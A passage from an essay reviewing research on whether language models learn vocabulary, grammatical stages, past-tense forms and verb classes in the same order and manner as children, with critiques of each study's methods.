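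Frank doubts that ordinary training provides a full equivalent. In-context learning typically emerges only after a model has trained on far more words than a child ever hears, and learning new words from a few examples may require training designed for that purpose. The model also loses the explanation once the story leaves its context window, whereas the child can still say "ibex" the next day. Models with a growing memory might keep it for longer.

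His experiments don't settle the question, because they track common words from a checklist and most of the models were trained on at most 24 million words. A more direct test would be to take early and late checkpoints of a large model, continue training each on sentences containing an invented word, and count how many sentences each needs to learn it. If the late checkpoint needed fewer, the model's learning would have sped up in the same sense as that of the child at the zoo.

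No detailed reply to the paper seems to have appeared yet. The nearest thing to a counterexample comes from Raviv and colleagues, who trained a separate speech model for each of eight children. They recorded the families' homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 960 days, transcribed the speech near the child and turned it back into clean synthetic speech. Each model processed the speech from one child's days in order, learning to divide the sound into short units and predict the next unit. A word counted as learned after 15 correct predictions.

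The models' vocabularies grew at nearly the same pace as the children's. On average, a model reached each milestone, from 10% to 90% of the checklist, within 22 days of the child's fitted curve. That curve showed the words the child understood rather than said, and after 16 months it was an extrapolation.

But Raviv and colleagues used the children's progress to set up the training. They chose the number of weight updates per hour of speech based on the age when the child understood 50 words. They also set the part of the model that predicts upcoming sounds to learn slowly at first and then faster, and timed this change to the age when the child knew about half the checklist. At the end of each day, the model trained again on samples of earlier speech, and the researchers chose the amount of this replay that best matched the child. Models with only one to five exposures to each day's amount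 of speech learned few words, and the final models had 25 to 40 exposures.

In the accumulator's terms, this schedule made the drops bigger as the model "aged". The close match fits the idea that maturation speeds up children's learning, but the researchers built the maturation into the schedule.

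## Do models and children master grammar in the same order?

Children reach each stage of grammar at very different ages, but they seem to go through the stages in much the same order. The first study to test language models against this order, using three stages, found that nearly all of them followed it. However, the models used a shortcut to help them pass the last stage.

### The order in which children build sentences

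The best evidence on the children's order comes from Hebrew. Friedmann and Reznick (2021), in *Stages rather than ages in the acquisition of movement structures*, asked 60 children aged two and three to repeat sentences, and analysed the everyday speech of 61 others aged one and a half to six. Friedmann, Belletti and Rizzi (2021), in *Growing trees*, sorted the structures into three stages:

- **Stage 1:** simple sentences with a subject and a verb, such as "The boy sang".
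- **Stage 2:** most questions, such as "What did the girl eat?", and sentences that open with an adverb, such as "Now I will take this fish".
- **Stage 3:** relative clauses ("the boy that I saw"), other embedded clauses ("I think that he left"), questions with "why", and sentences that put the object first for emphasis ("This book I like").

The evidence is which structures occur together in a child's speech. Of 56 children with one speech sample each, six used none of the structures, seven used only simple sentences, nine also asked questions, and 34 had reached the third stage. Only one child didn't fit the pattern, using relative clauses but no questions. Age was a poor predictor of stage, since one child was already in the second stage at 18 months and another was still in the first at 26 months.

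Friedmann and colleagues explain the stages using linguists' tree diagrams of sentences. The verb and its subject are at the bottom of the tree, most question words attach higher up, and words like "that" and "why" attach near the top. In their account, a young child has only the lower part of the tree, which grows upwards as the child matures.

Some of this order also appears in other languages. Moscati and Rizzi (2021), in *The layered syntactic structure*, found that Italian children started asking "why" questions later than other wh-questions. But Bosch (2025) argues that object-first sentences appear late only in certain languages. If so, at least part of the order depends on what children hear.

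### Forty-eight runs of GPT-2

For *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 small GPT-2 models for ten passes over about 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. The models differed only in their random seeds. Every 100 training steps, they tested each model on 96 sets of minimal pairs from BLiMP, Zorro and BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

All the models finished above chance on 64 of the 96 sets. For each model, Evanson and colleagues ranked these 64 sets by how soon the model reached 90% of its final accuracy on each. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.743, so the order was largely the same from run to run.

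They then compared the models with Friedmann's published results, which they describe as covering 54 children. Only three of the tests had a good match in the children's data:

| Stage | What the child does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses a simple sentence | Chooses the right verb form in a simple sentence |
| 2 | Asks a question with a word like "what" | Chooses the right verb form in a question |
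| 3 | Uses a relative clause | Chooses the right verb form after a relative clause, as in "The cat that the lady feeds is hungry" |

In 46 of the 48 models, the three skills appeared in the children's order.

The two columns use different criteria. A child passes by using the structure in a speech sample, which contained 151 utterances on average. A model only has to prefer "is" to "are" more often than chance, and never has to produce a relative clause.

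The children's relative clauses also differ from those in the models' test. Friedmann and colleagues note that many studies have found children struggling until about age six with sentences like "the cat that the lady feeds", in which one full noun phrase has moved across another. The children's recordings contain no relative clauses of this kind. Theirs had a pronoun or no spoken subject inside the clause, as in "Here is the gorilla that you found". A child in the third stage might therefore fail the models' test.

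The match also depends on how the researchers decided when a model had learned a skill. For the comparison with children, they counted a skill as learned once accuracy passed 55%, barely above guessing. When they instead required 90% of the model's final accuracy, agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills learned, and one of the long-distance question tests was among the first. Evanson and colleagues suspect that this odd result comes from tests with low final scores, where random fluctuation can push a model past 90% of its final accuracy early.

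### "The cat of the ladies is"

A model can often choose the right verb form without finding the subject. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", both nouns are singular, so a model that simply matches the verb to the nearest noun gets the answer right. "The cat of the ladies is hungry" separates this shortcut from the rule:

| Beginning of the sentence | Subject | Nearest noun | The rule gives | The shortcut gives |
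|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat of the lady ... | singular | singular | is | is |
| The cat of the ladies ... | singular | plural | is | are |
| The cats of the ladies ... | plural | plural | are | are |
| The cats of the lady ... | plural | singular | are | is |

The models did much worse when Evanson and colleagues scored only the second and fourth kinds of sentence, where one noun is singular and the other plural. They barely reached chance on the second-stage structure, which includes sentences like these, and did not get above chance on the third-stage structure, which has a relative clause, as in "The cat that the ladies feed is hungry". Their overall scores had looked respectable because they did well when the nouns were both singular or both plural.

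Suppose half the test sentences have a misleading noun. A model that always followed the shortcut would get every easy sentence right and every misleading one wrong, averaging 50%. A model that scored 95% on the easy sentences and 25% on the misleading ones would average 60%. Under the 55% threshold, it would count as having learned the structure, even though it got three-quarters of the sentences wrong where the rule and the shortcut disagreed.

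Evanson and colleagues conclude that their models learned the syntax of the first two stages and relied on a shortcut in the third. That conclusion seems too strong for the second stage, since a model that barely reaches chance on the misleading sentences has not shown that it uses the rule there either. The test provides evidence of real agreement only in simple sentences, which have no second noun to mislead the model.

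GPT-2 large, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, scored above 75% on the misleading sentences in these structures and beat chance on 93 of the 96 tests. Models with this design can therefore move beyond the shortcut. Evanson and colleagues credit the larger amount of text, more than 200 times their 181 megabytes, but GPT-2 large is also a much bigger network, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

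Bazin and colleagues cite estimates that children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. The small models read about 100 million words and went through them ten times, so they didn't fail because they had less input than a child.

### What agreement among 48 runs can prove

Three skills can come in six orders. Evanson and colleagues calculate that the probability of 46 models all matching the children's order by chance is (1/6)⁴⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁶. This calculation assumes that each model learned independently and could have followed any of the six orders.

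But the 48 models had the same design, training text and tests, so if something about Wikipedia or the test sentences made the question test easier than the relative-clause test, it would do so in nearly every run. The agreement among the runs shows that the order is not due to the random seed. The 48 runs are little better than one run as evidence that models and children learn alike, and an arbitrary order of three skills would match the children's one time in six.

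Testing more skills would strengthen the evidence most, though testing models with different designs and training texts would also help. Ten skills can be learned in more than 3.6 million orders, so even a partial match between models and children would be hard to attribute to chance. But it is difficult to find tests that measure the same ten skills in both.

### Do the skills start together or one after another?

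Two learners can pass the same milestones in the same order but learn in different ways. In parallel learning, all skills start improving at the same time, but some improve faster. In sequential learning, a harder skill doesn't start improving until the learner has mastered the easier ones.

Suppose accuracy starts at 50% on every test and a skill counts as learned at 55%. A parallel learner might gain five percentage points every 1,000 steps on simple sentences but only one point on relative clauses. It would pass the threshold for simple sentences at step 1,000 and for relative clauses at step 5,000. Another learner might learn simple sentences at the same rate but make no progress on relative clauses until step 4,000, then gain five points in the next 1,000 steps. It would pass both thresholds at the same steps as the parallel learner.

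Recordings of children usually show only whether a structure has appeared, so researchers can't easily use them to tell whether children learn structures one after another or in parallel. They can tell from a model's checkpoints, and Evanson and colleagues concluded that their models learned in parallel. They divided the tests into those the models learned early, in the middle and late, and found that in all three groups, 95% of the tests had begun to improve within the first 300 steps.

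These early gains may have little to do with grammar. By step 300, the models had processed about 2.5 million tokens. At a similar point, the GPT-2 models that Chang and colleagues studied produced almost nothing but "the", commas and full stops. A model at that stage can improve on a minimal pair if the grammatical sentence contains the more frequent words.

One of Evanson and colleagues' own results also supports this. Early in training, the models favoured plural verbs whatever the subject was, so accuracy rose sharply on sentences that needed a plural verb and fell on those that needed a singular one. This bias later disappeared in simple sentences but lasted throughout training in the two harder structures.

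Jian and Manning reported the opposite pattern, in which skills start abruptly and one at a time. They measured how much a GPT-2 model's predictions differed between two kinds of sentence. Before training step 100, the model began to distinguish verbs that take an object from verbs that don't. After step 100, it began to distinguish classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion. Around step 1,000 or later, it began to distinguish relative clauses from other clauses. The order was the same in three runs, and the difference in predictions stayed near zero until each skill began.

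Jian and Manning suggest that the two studies' results conflict because they measured different things. Their measure directly tracks which words the model predicts in a structure, while Evanson and colleagues used accuracy on verb agreement to infer whether the model had learned the structure. That accuracy can rise or fall before a model has learned anything about the structure, as the plural bias shows. Evanson and colleagues also averaged many noisy curves within each group, which can make a series of separate jumps look like a smooth rise.

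The studies may disagree less than their terms suggest. Evanson and colleagues call learning sequential only if one skill is complete before the next begins. In Jian and Manning's model, the difference between verbs of giving and verbs of motion kept growing until step 3,000, well after relative clauses had started to separate. The skills started at different times, but the model was still improving on the earlier ones when the later ones began. Researchers could test whether any real conflict remains by applying both measures to the same structures and checkpoints.

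### The order of skills in larger models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?*, by Emmy Liu and colleagues, is the most extensive recent study of learning order. It covers a much wider range of skills, following 91 tasks in models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. The models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about what a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change letters to upper or lower case, then to form plurals and "-ing" forms, then to translate words, and finally to do harder tasks such as multi-step arithmetic.

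With a fixed threshold of 80% accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models came from four families with different designs and training texts, so this is much broader evidence for a shared order than 48 runs of one model. The correlation was 0.87 even between Amber, which trained mostly on ordinary language, and Crystal, whose training text included far more program code. But the agreement depends on using a fixed threshold.

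Liu and colleagues also built 38 composite tasks by chaining simple ones. To turn "run" into "RUNNING", for example, a model has to add the ending and capitalize the letters. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the model learned the composite task no earlier than its components. In the other 22, it learned the composite task before at least one component, and in three of those, before both.

This tendency is weaker evidence than it may seem that models use simpler skills as building blocks, because it could also appear if the skills were learned in parallel. If a model adds the ending correctly 85% of the time and capitalizes correctly 85% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will do both correctly 72% of the time. It will therefore pass an 80% threshold on each component before it passes on the combined task, even if all three abilities have been improving together from the start.

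Combining two operations may be partly a skill of its own, which the model can apply to many pairs. Liu and colleagues also predicted each composite's learning curve from the curves of tasks that the model represented similarly internally. When these tasks included other composites, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. When the researchers used only simple tasks, the average error in predicted accuracy grew by 13.5 percentage points.

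The study provides little evidence about the stages of children's grammar. Few of its 91 tasks concern grammar, and none involves relative clauses. Its checkpoints are also about 20 billion tokens apart, roughly 200 times the 100 million words a child encounters growing up. Bazin and colleagues conclude that models trained on small collections of text learn much of their syntax from fewer than 10 million words. Models would therefore have learned most of a young child's grammar before the study's first measurement.

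### Word forms and word meanings

Children combine words before they add endings, so an English-speaking child might say "two shoe" before "two shoes". *A computational operationalisation of competing maturational theories of syntactic development* (Marcheva-Nash, Salhan and Sun, 2026) traces this observation to Brown's 1973 work.

In October 2026, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues reported what looks like the reverse order in language models. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* uses 32 short prompts that they wrote, each paired with a right and a wrong ending, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". The full stop rules out continuations like "book covers". Pythia's preference for the right forms began to develop by about 100 million training tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion.

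To study meaning, Abkenar and colleagues measured how similar the vector representing each word inside the model was to its final value. This similarity began to rise only after well over a billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. They conclude that models master word forms before word meanings.

This conclusion is doubtful because it relies on comparing each word's vector with its final value to measure meaning. Every vector matches its final value at the end of training, even if the model has learned nothing about what the word means. A vector can also keep moving long after it has become useful. For example, if the vectors for "cat" and "dog" moved together, their similarity to their final values would change, but they would stay close to each other. A better test would measure when "cat" becomes closer to "dog" than to "cup".

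The models also did not always master the forms. All the Pythia models favoured "This book is my" over "This book is mine", which Abkenar and colleagues attribute to the frequency of "is my". The two smallest also failed on "He sees you". With only 32 prompts, a few common phrases can strongly affect the average.

Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* They trained small GPT-2 models on 10 million tokens of speech or writing. To test verb meaning, they had the models choose between pairs such as "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" and the same sentence with "try" instead of "sit". To test grammar, they used subject-verb agreement, as in "The painter in front of the waiter enjoys". The models learned to choose suitable verbs before they became reliable at agreement, most clearly when trained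 on speech to children.

That seems closer to how children learn, but the two tests may not be equally hard. Nearby words such as "stool" can help a model predict "sit", while some of the agreement sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb. Changing either test could change which skill appears first, so it is too early to say whether models learn form or meaning first.

Tokenization also complicates the comparison with children. Children seem to learn a noun first and its plural ending later, but a model can learn "books" as a word in its own right, because common forms like "book" and "books" are usually separate tokens. The order in which children learn grammar may also vary by language. Friedmann and colleagues found no number agreement errors in the simple sentences of Hebrew-speaking children, even at the earliest stage.

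### Is it frequency or complexity?

Sentences with relative clauses are rarer and more complex than simple sentences, and either difference could explain why models and children learn them later. Evanson and colleagues leave both explanations open, as do Jian and Manning, who call for research to distinguish the two explanations.

For children, maturation is a third possibility. Marcheva-Nash and colleagues tested whether the order proposed by Friedmann and colleagues would help a learner. Their program, which was not a neural network, was given the possible rules of grammar and estimated how often each applied in 126,152 sentences spoken to children. In one condition, the rules became available from the bottom of the tree up. In another, rules for conversational elements such as interjections came early and those for fuller verb phrases came last, roughly as a rival theory proposes. In a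 third, all the rules were available from the start.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the reference analyses, the program averaged 0.806 with the bottom-up order, 0.795 with the rival order and 0.800 with no stages. The bottom-up order reliably beat the rival, probably because the rival introduced verb phrases so late, but it was only slightly better than having no stages. The experiment also imposed each order on the learner, so it can't show which order would arise naturally. Language models learn skills in a fairly stable order without any such schedule, so stages in children's grammar don't by themselves prove maturation.

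"Why" questions are a useful test case because they look no harder than "where" questions. In the analysis that Friedmann and colleagues adopt, "why", unlike "what", does not have to move from another position in the sentence. None of the children in the first two stages asked "why", but half of those in the third did, and one child asked 64 "why" questions in a single recording. Friedmann and colleagues take this as support for the growing tree. But "why" might appear late for other reasons. Parents might ask toddlers "where" more often than "why", and a child needs some grasp of causes to ask why something happened.

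Existing checkpoints could be used to test roughly whether frequency alone explains the order in which a model learns grammar. Suppose one structure occurs once in every 20 words of the training text and another once in every 500. If the model learns the first after 2 million words, it has seen 100,000 examples. If frequency alone sets the order, it should learn the second after 50 million words, when it has also seen 100,000 examples. If it needs 250 million words, it has used five times as many examples, and something besides frequency makes the structure harder. However, the number of examples needed may vary even between equally complex structures. Evanson and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models learned rarer patterns later but from fewer examples.

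Changing the training text would give a clearer answer. Simple sentences and relative clauses are a poor pair for this, because "The boy that I saw sang" also contains the simple pattern "The boy sang". Adding relative clauses therefore adds practice with simple sentences too. Questions and relative clauses are easier to vary separately. Researchers could train otherwise identical models on three versions of a text:

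| Training text | Order if frequency decides | Order if complexity decides |
|---|---|---|
| More questions than relative clauses | Questions first | Questions first |
| Equal numbers of both | About the same time | Questions first |
| More relative clauses than questions | Relative clauses first | Questions first |

The second column assumes that relative clauses are the more complex structure, as Friedmann's stages suggest. The tests would also need plenty of sentences like "The cat that the ladies feed is hungry". Without them, the experiment might only measure how soon each model learns to match the verb to the nearest noun.

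## Do models learn single cases first and rules later?

A learner can store particular forms, such as "walked" and "went", and later pick up the grammatical pattern most of them share, or it can pick up the pattern early and learn the exceptions afterwards. The English past tense is the classic test case because children make a revealing mistake while learning it, such as saying "goed" instead of "went".

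### From "went" to "goed" and back

Many children say "went" correctly for some time, then sometimes say "goed", and eventually stop making this error. Linguists call the error overregularization because the child applies a regular pattern to an exception. Accuracy on irregular verbs starts high, dips and recovers as the child gets older, so researchers call the curve U-shaped.

The dip is shallow. Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in language acquisition*, analysed 11,521 irregular past-tense forms in the everyday speech of 83 children. The median rate of overregularization was 2.5%. The errors affected most irregular verbs and continued at a roughly constant rate from age two into the school years. Later studies cited by Kodner and Khalifa (2022), in *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2022 Shared Task 0*, put the rate at 8% to 10%. Even at 10%, children say the correct form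 nine times for every error, so they keep using "went" after they start to say "goed".

Marcus and colleagues confirmed that children use irregular past tense forms correctly for a long time before they make their first error. The errors begin when children start to mark the past tense of regular verbs reliably, and so stop saying things like "Yesterday I walk". Children make fewer errors on the irregular forms that their parents use more often.

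The researchers explain all this with memory and a rule. The child looks up the past tense of "go" in memory, and finding "went" blocks the rule that adds "-ed". If the child finds "went" 39 times out of 40, the rule produces "goed" the one time the child doesn't. Errors become rarer as the memory gets stronger, and the child never has to unlearn the rule.

Children rarely make the opposite error, such as "frew" for "fried". Kodner and Khalifa cite a rate below 0.2%. They also describe a 1958 experiment with invented verbs such as "gling". Some adults gave the past tense as "glung" or "glang", but 83 of 86 young children either said "glinged" or gave no answer. The children who said "glinged" can't have memorized it, so they must have applied a general pattern.

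### The past-tense debate

In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland built a small neural network that took in the sounds of a verb and produced the sounds of its past tense. It had no rule for "-ed" and no separate list of exceptions. The same connection weights handled "walk" and "go", yet the network's errors during training broadly followed the children's U-shape. According to *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that people could know the past tense without relying on explicit rules. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) describes the larger issue as whether such networks could replace the models of learning that linguists had drawn from their theories.

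Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 that the U-shape came from the training schedule. Rumelhart and McClelland had started with irregular verbs and then suddenly added many regular ones, which made the network more likely to add "-ed". But the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in the speech children hear stays constant. Marcus and colleagues later found that overregularization did not increase with the number or share of regular verbs in parents' speech, children's speech or children's vocabularies.

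The network also didn't learn the past tense very well. It gave wrong or ambiguous answers for 37 of 86 test verbs, and Pinker and Prince estimated that it ranked the right form highest for only about 67% of English verbs. Some of its errors, such as "pang" for "pinged", were unlike children's. Pinker and Prince proposed separate systems for regular and irregular verbs. Their critique persuaded many linguists that neural networks weren't worth pursuing as models of language.

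Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, repeated the exercise with a modern network. One LSTM read a verb's sounds one by one, and another produced the past tense. They trained the network on 80% of a list of 4,039 verbs, of which 168 were irregular, and kept the list the same throughout training. The network was then right on 99.8% of the training verbs. On verbs it hadn't seen, it was right on 98.9% of the regular ones but only 29% of the irregular ones. All its errors on those irregular verbs were overregularizations such as "throwed", which a person who had never heard "threw" would probably say too.

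This answered the complaint about accuracy, but the network's accuracy on irregular verbs as a group did not rise, fall and rise again as children's does. Instead, individual verbs switched back and forth between correct and incorrect forms. The network's past tense of "cling" was "clinged" after 5 passes through the list, "clung" after 11, "clinged" after 14, "clung" after 18, "clinged" after 21 and "clung" after 28. Earlier researchers had described similar switching in children and called it a micro U-shape, but in this case the network started with the error, whereas children start with the correct form.

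Kodner and Khalifa then organized a competition in which neural systems learned from up to 1,000 verbs sampled from speech to children. The three systems that other teams entered applied "-ed" readily after only 100 verbs, although a child may need a few hundred verbs to do so. After 1,000 verbs, they gave irregular forms to 1.6% to 6.5% of regular test verbs, such as "chept" for "cheeped" and "whought" for "whizzed". Always adding "-ed" would have scored 92.8% on the test, and none of the three did better, even when spelling mistakes weren't counted as errors.

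Those error rates are far above children's 0.2%, but the comparison is a little unfair. The systems had never encountered the test verbs, while most verbs in a child's everyday speech are familiar.

### "Ate" and "eated" in language models

All these networks were trained to turn one form of a verb into another, which is practice no child gets. A language model must learn the past tense from running text, which is closer to a child's situation. *Modeling Overregularization in Children with Small Language Models* (Haga, Sugawara and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such models overregularize.

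The researchers trained two small GPT-style models, one with 11 million weights and one with 30 million, and BabyBERTa, which fills in hidden words as BERT does. The training text was about 5 million words of child-directed speech, half a million sentences from Wikipedia, or both. Most of the models read and predicted text letter by letter. The researchers repeated each training run with five random seeds.

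The test used 1,000 sets of sentences that worked like minimal pairs, such as "John wrote this article", "John writed this article" and "John wroted this article". The researchers tested a verb only after both its basic form and its past tense had occurred in the training text, because the U-shape concerns verbs that a child has already used correctly.

Across all the verbs, the models did not learn as children do. Accuracy dipped between about steps 200 and 4,000 in most of the letter-by-letter GPT models, but it started at around 50% or lower and finished near 50%, no better than chance. BabyBERTa preferred the overregularized form more than 80% of the time, except early in training.

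The results varied widely when Haga and colleagues divided the verbs into eight classes according to how their sounds change. The following are for the GPT-style model trained on speech to children:

| Verb class | What the model preferred |
|---|---|
| "Shut", "hurt", "upset" (no change) | The correct form throughout |
| "Bring", "have", "buy", "make", "catch", "teach" | The correct form, then the overregularized form, then increasingly the correct form |
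| "Build", "bend", "spend" | The overregularized form about 90% of the time, even at the end |

The second class showed the U-shape. The model favoured the correct forms from about step 1,000 to step 2,000, then forms like "maked" until about step 4,000, and then gradually returned to "made". But it had also favoured the overregularized forms in the first 1,000 steps, a stage that children don't have. The pattern was clear only for "have" and "make", and the curve was still fluctuating at the end of training. One class out of eight is weak evidence for a childlike U-shape when the curves are this unstable.

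The kinds of error did not match children's development either. Children generally say "eated" more often than "ated", but "ated" becomes the more common error when they are older and rarely overregularize. The GPT models preferred "eated" throughout. BabyBERTa mostly preferred "ated", and only the version trained on Wikipedia switched from "eated" to "ated" as children do.

These percentages also can't be compared directly with the 2.5% for children. A child's error rate is the share of past-tense forms the child gets wrong, but the test records only which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. A model that gave "ate" a 60% chance and "eated" a 40% chance in every sentence would score 100% on the test, yet it would produce "eated" far more often than a child does when generating its own text. To compare the two, researchers would need to have the model complete sentences like "Yesterday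 she ..." many times and count the errors.

### When "wrote" is a single unit

The results also depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. When Haga and colleagues used an ordinary tokenizer instead of splitting text into single letters, it kept many past-tense forms whole, so a form like "wrote" could be one token.

If "walked" is also a single token, the model's input doesn't show that it ends like "jumped" and "played", though the model could still learn that these words occur in similar contexts. The model would also have to build "writed" from pieces that almost never occur together, so it might give "wrote" a higher probability only because "wrote" is a token it has often seen in training.

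A model that reads letters can learn the suffix and overapply it. Suppose such a model has reached "John wr" and gives "o" a probability of 1/4 and "i" a probability of 3/4, because "write" and "writing" are more common than "wrote". Suppose also that the remaining letters are easy to predict, except for the final "d" in "writed". With invented probabilities for that "d", surprisal might change like this:

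| Stage | Probability of "d" after "write" | Surprisal of "wrote" | Surprisal of "writed" | Preferred form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning "-ed" | 1/64 | 2 bits | 6.4 bits | "wrote" |
| After learning "-ed" for verbs in general | 1/2 | 2 bits | 1.4 bits | "writed" |
| After learning that "write" is an exception | 1/64 | 2 bits | 6.4 bits | "wrote" |

The model's preference goes from right to wrong and back without any change in its knowledge of "wrote". A model could also prefer "writed" simply because the letters of "write" are so common, which has little to do with a rule. Haga and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, because many of their test sentences contained no word like "yesterday" to call for the past tense.

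Changing the tokenizer to split past-tense forms into pieces led the models to choose the correct form more often by the end of training, but still only about 60% of the time. These models were very small and trained on little text, so we can conclude little from their failure about language models in general.

Larger models with public checkpoints could provide a better test. The closest test so far is *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, but all its wrong answers are real words, such as "call" where "called" belongs. It reports a U-shape across models of different sizes, not within one model as it learns. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights failed on "Smiles indicate happiness", while some smaller models and the largest one succeeded.

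### A U-shape without language

Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, reproduced the U-shape in a problem that involves no words. A small network received a number x between 0 and 1 and had to learn to output sin(2πx), a smooth wave, except when x was between 0.55 and 0.70, where the correct output was 0.8 higher than the wave. About 15% of the training examples were exceptions, and that share stayed the same throughout training.

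The advantage of this problem is that both the regular answer and the correct answer are known for every exception. Sabatelli measured how far the network's output lay above the regular answer:

offset = average of (network's output − regular answer), over the exceptions

An offset of 0 means the network treats the exceptions as regular, like a child who says "goed". An offset of 0.8 means it gets them right. Averaged over 20 runs, the offset rose to about 0.65, fell to 0.43 and then rose towards 0.8. The network kept improving on the regular examples while it got worse on the exceptions.

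The fall was larger when exceptions were rarer. It was about 0.5 when they made up 2.5% of the examples, and almost zero when they made up 40%. Similarly, children make more errors on irregular forms their parents seldom use. Sabatelli also replaced the wave with three other curves. Two produced a U-shape, but the third produced almost none.

The experiment shows that a network can get worse at exceptions and then recover even if its training examples stay the same, so a U-shape doesn't require the change of schedule that Rumelhart and McClelland used. But it's doubtful whether the network had learned the exceptions before it lost them. The regular answers in the exceptional range average about −0.7, so the correct answers average about 0.1. A network that had learned nothing and output 0 for every number would already have an offset of 0.7, and would then seem to lose the exceptions as it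 learned the wave.

The same calculation could explain why one curve gave no U-shape. For the three curves that did, a constant output of 0 gives an offset between about 0.7 and 0.9, close to the correct 0.8. For the remaining curve it gives about −0.5, so the network has no early success to lose. One control would be to make the exceptions 0.8 lower than the wave instead of higher. If the U-shape disappeared, the early success would have come from the correct answers happening to be close to 0.

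Even if the effect passes that test, a toy problem can only show that such an effect is possible. The exceptions here are all neighbours that differ from the rule in the same way, somewhat like "sing" and "ring", whereas "went" has no such neighbours. The network also has nothing like the child's choice between looking up a word and applying a rule. Experiments with language are needed to test whether the same competition causes "goed".

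### Examples first or categories first?

The same question arises for sentences. A child could learn each verb of giving, such as "give" or "sell", separately, or treat these verbs from the start as a class distinct from verbs of motion such as "go".

According to exemplar-first accounts, children begin by storing the particular phrases they hear. They form general patterns later, as they accumulate examples and draw analogies between them. Jian and Manning cite evidence that young children often use a verb only with the nouns and in the structures they have heard with it. Children also seem to learn even basic word order slowly.

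According to abstraction-first accounts, children form general categories early and use them to learn new words. When young children hear an unfamiliar verb, as in "The duck is gorping the bunny", they can infer from the sentence structure alone that the duck is doing something to the bunny. They also extend patterns to words that don't allow them, as in "you can't happy me", which they are unlikely to have heard from an adult.

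None of this evidence settles whether children learn single cases or rules first. A child who says only "want milk" and "want ball" may know a general pattern but have few occasions to show it in an hour's recording. A two-year-old who understands "gorping" has already heard millions of words, so the ability could have come from stored examples. A child could produce "You can't happy me" by analogy with a few remembered sentences. Many researchers now think children use both kinds of knowledge, but that view leaves open which develops first.

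### "Give" and "go" in GPT-2

Researchers can look directly at whether single cases come before rules by comparing a model's checkpoints. Jian and Manning followed GPT-2 small through 450 checkpoints. They collected about 1,800 sentence beginnings with 35 verbs like "give" and about 1,900 with 36 verbs like "go", all ending in "to the". For each verb, they averaged the model's probabilities for the next token. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much these averages differed between any two verbs.

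Suppose that only four words could come next, and that a trained model gave them these probabilities:

| Verb | "public" | "family" | "airport" | "scene" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "give" | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| "sell" | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| "go" | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

The model treats "give" as nearly the same as "sell" (a divergence of 0.009 bits) but quite different from "go" (0.28 bits).

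Jian and Manning measured when a model begins to learn verb classes and when it begins to learn about single verbs. They counted class learning as starting when verbs became reliably closer to their own class than to the other one, and single-verb learning as starting when verbs within a class began to differ from one another. If the model stored examples first, verbs in the same class, such as "give" and "sell", should begin to differ before the two classes separate.

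The classes separated about 50 steps before the verbs within them began to differ, so individual verbs did not come first. In a second comparison, between verbs like "speak" ("speak with the") and verbs like "spray" ("sprayed the table with the"), both changes happened at the same time. Differences between individual verbs then kept growing until the end of training. The pattern was the same in three runs with different random seeds.

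As a check, Jian and Manning built an exemplar learner that only counted which words occurred near each verb. In this learner, verbs of the same class first drifted apart and then came together as the counts grew, and the classes became clearly distinct only late. Jian and Manning conclude that GPT-2 learns abstractions first and that the training text alone doesn't explain why. They also point out that the model learned its categories from the text, whereas some abstraction-first theories hold that children are born with them.

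Some of what the model learned was less general than the rest. It began to distinguish relative clauses from other clauses at a median of step 950 for verbs like "speak", but not until step 1,900 for verbs like "give". A learner with one general rule for relative clauses should have applied it to both groups of verbs at the same time, unless something else about the sentences with verbs like "give" delayed it.

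### Can a learner with no categories pass the same test?

Jian and Manning tested one network design on English and compared it with one exemplar learner. In *Exemplars in Disguise* (August 2026), Houghton and Kapatsinski showed that other exemplar learners can produce the same learning order as GPT-2. Their simulated learners kept a separate record for each verb, so what they learned about "give" could not affect "sell", and they could not form a class of verbs.

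In the simplest version, the learner starts by giving every word the same probability and moves smoothly towards the true probabilities for each verb. We can apply this to the example above, where equal probabilities would be 25% each:

| Progress | "give" compared with "sell" | "give" compared with "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0005 bits | 0.010 bits |
| 60% | 0.004 bits | 0.096 bits |
| 100% | 0.009 bits | 0.28 bits |

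The learner acquires both differences at the same rate, but the difference between classes is larger, so it becomes detectable sooner. With a cutoff of 0.005 bits, the classes would separate before the learner was 20% of the way through learning, while "give" and "sell" would separate only after 60%. The study's criteria make this order more likely, because the test for classes requires only that one set of differences be consistently larger than another, however small both are, while the test for single verbs requires the differences to reach a fixed size. In 5,400 simulations of this learner, the classes separated first 85% of the time.

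A more realistic learner updates its estimates from one example at a time:

P(word | verb) = (count + k) / (n + kV)

Here "count" is how often the word has followed the verb, n is the number of examples of the verb so far, and V is the vocabulary size, which was 1,000. The larger the constant k, the more examples it takes to move the probabilities away from their starting values. Before any examples, every word has a probability of 0.1%. If "airport" then follows "go" in the first example, its probability rises to 9.2% when k is 0.01, but only to 0.2% when k is 1.

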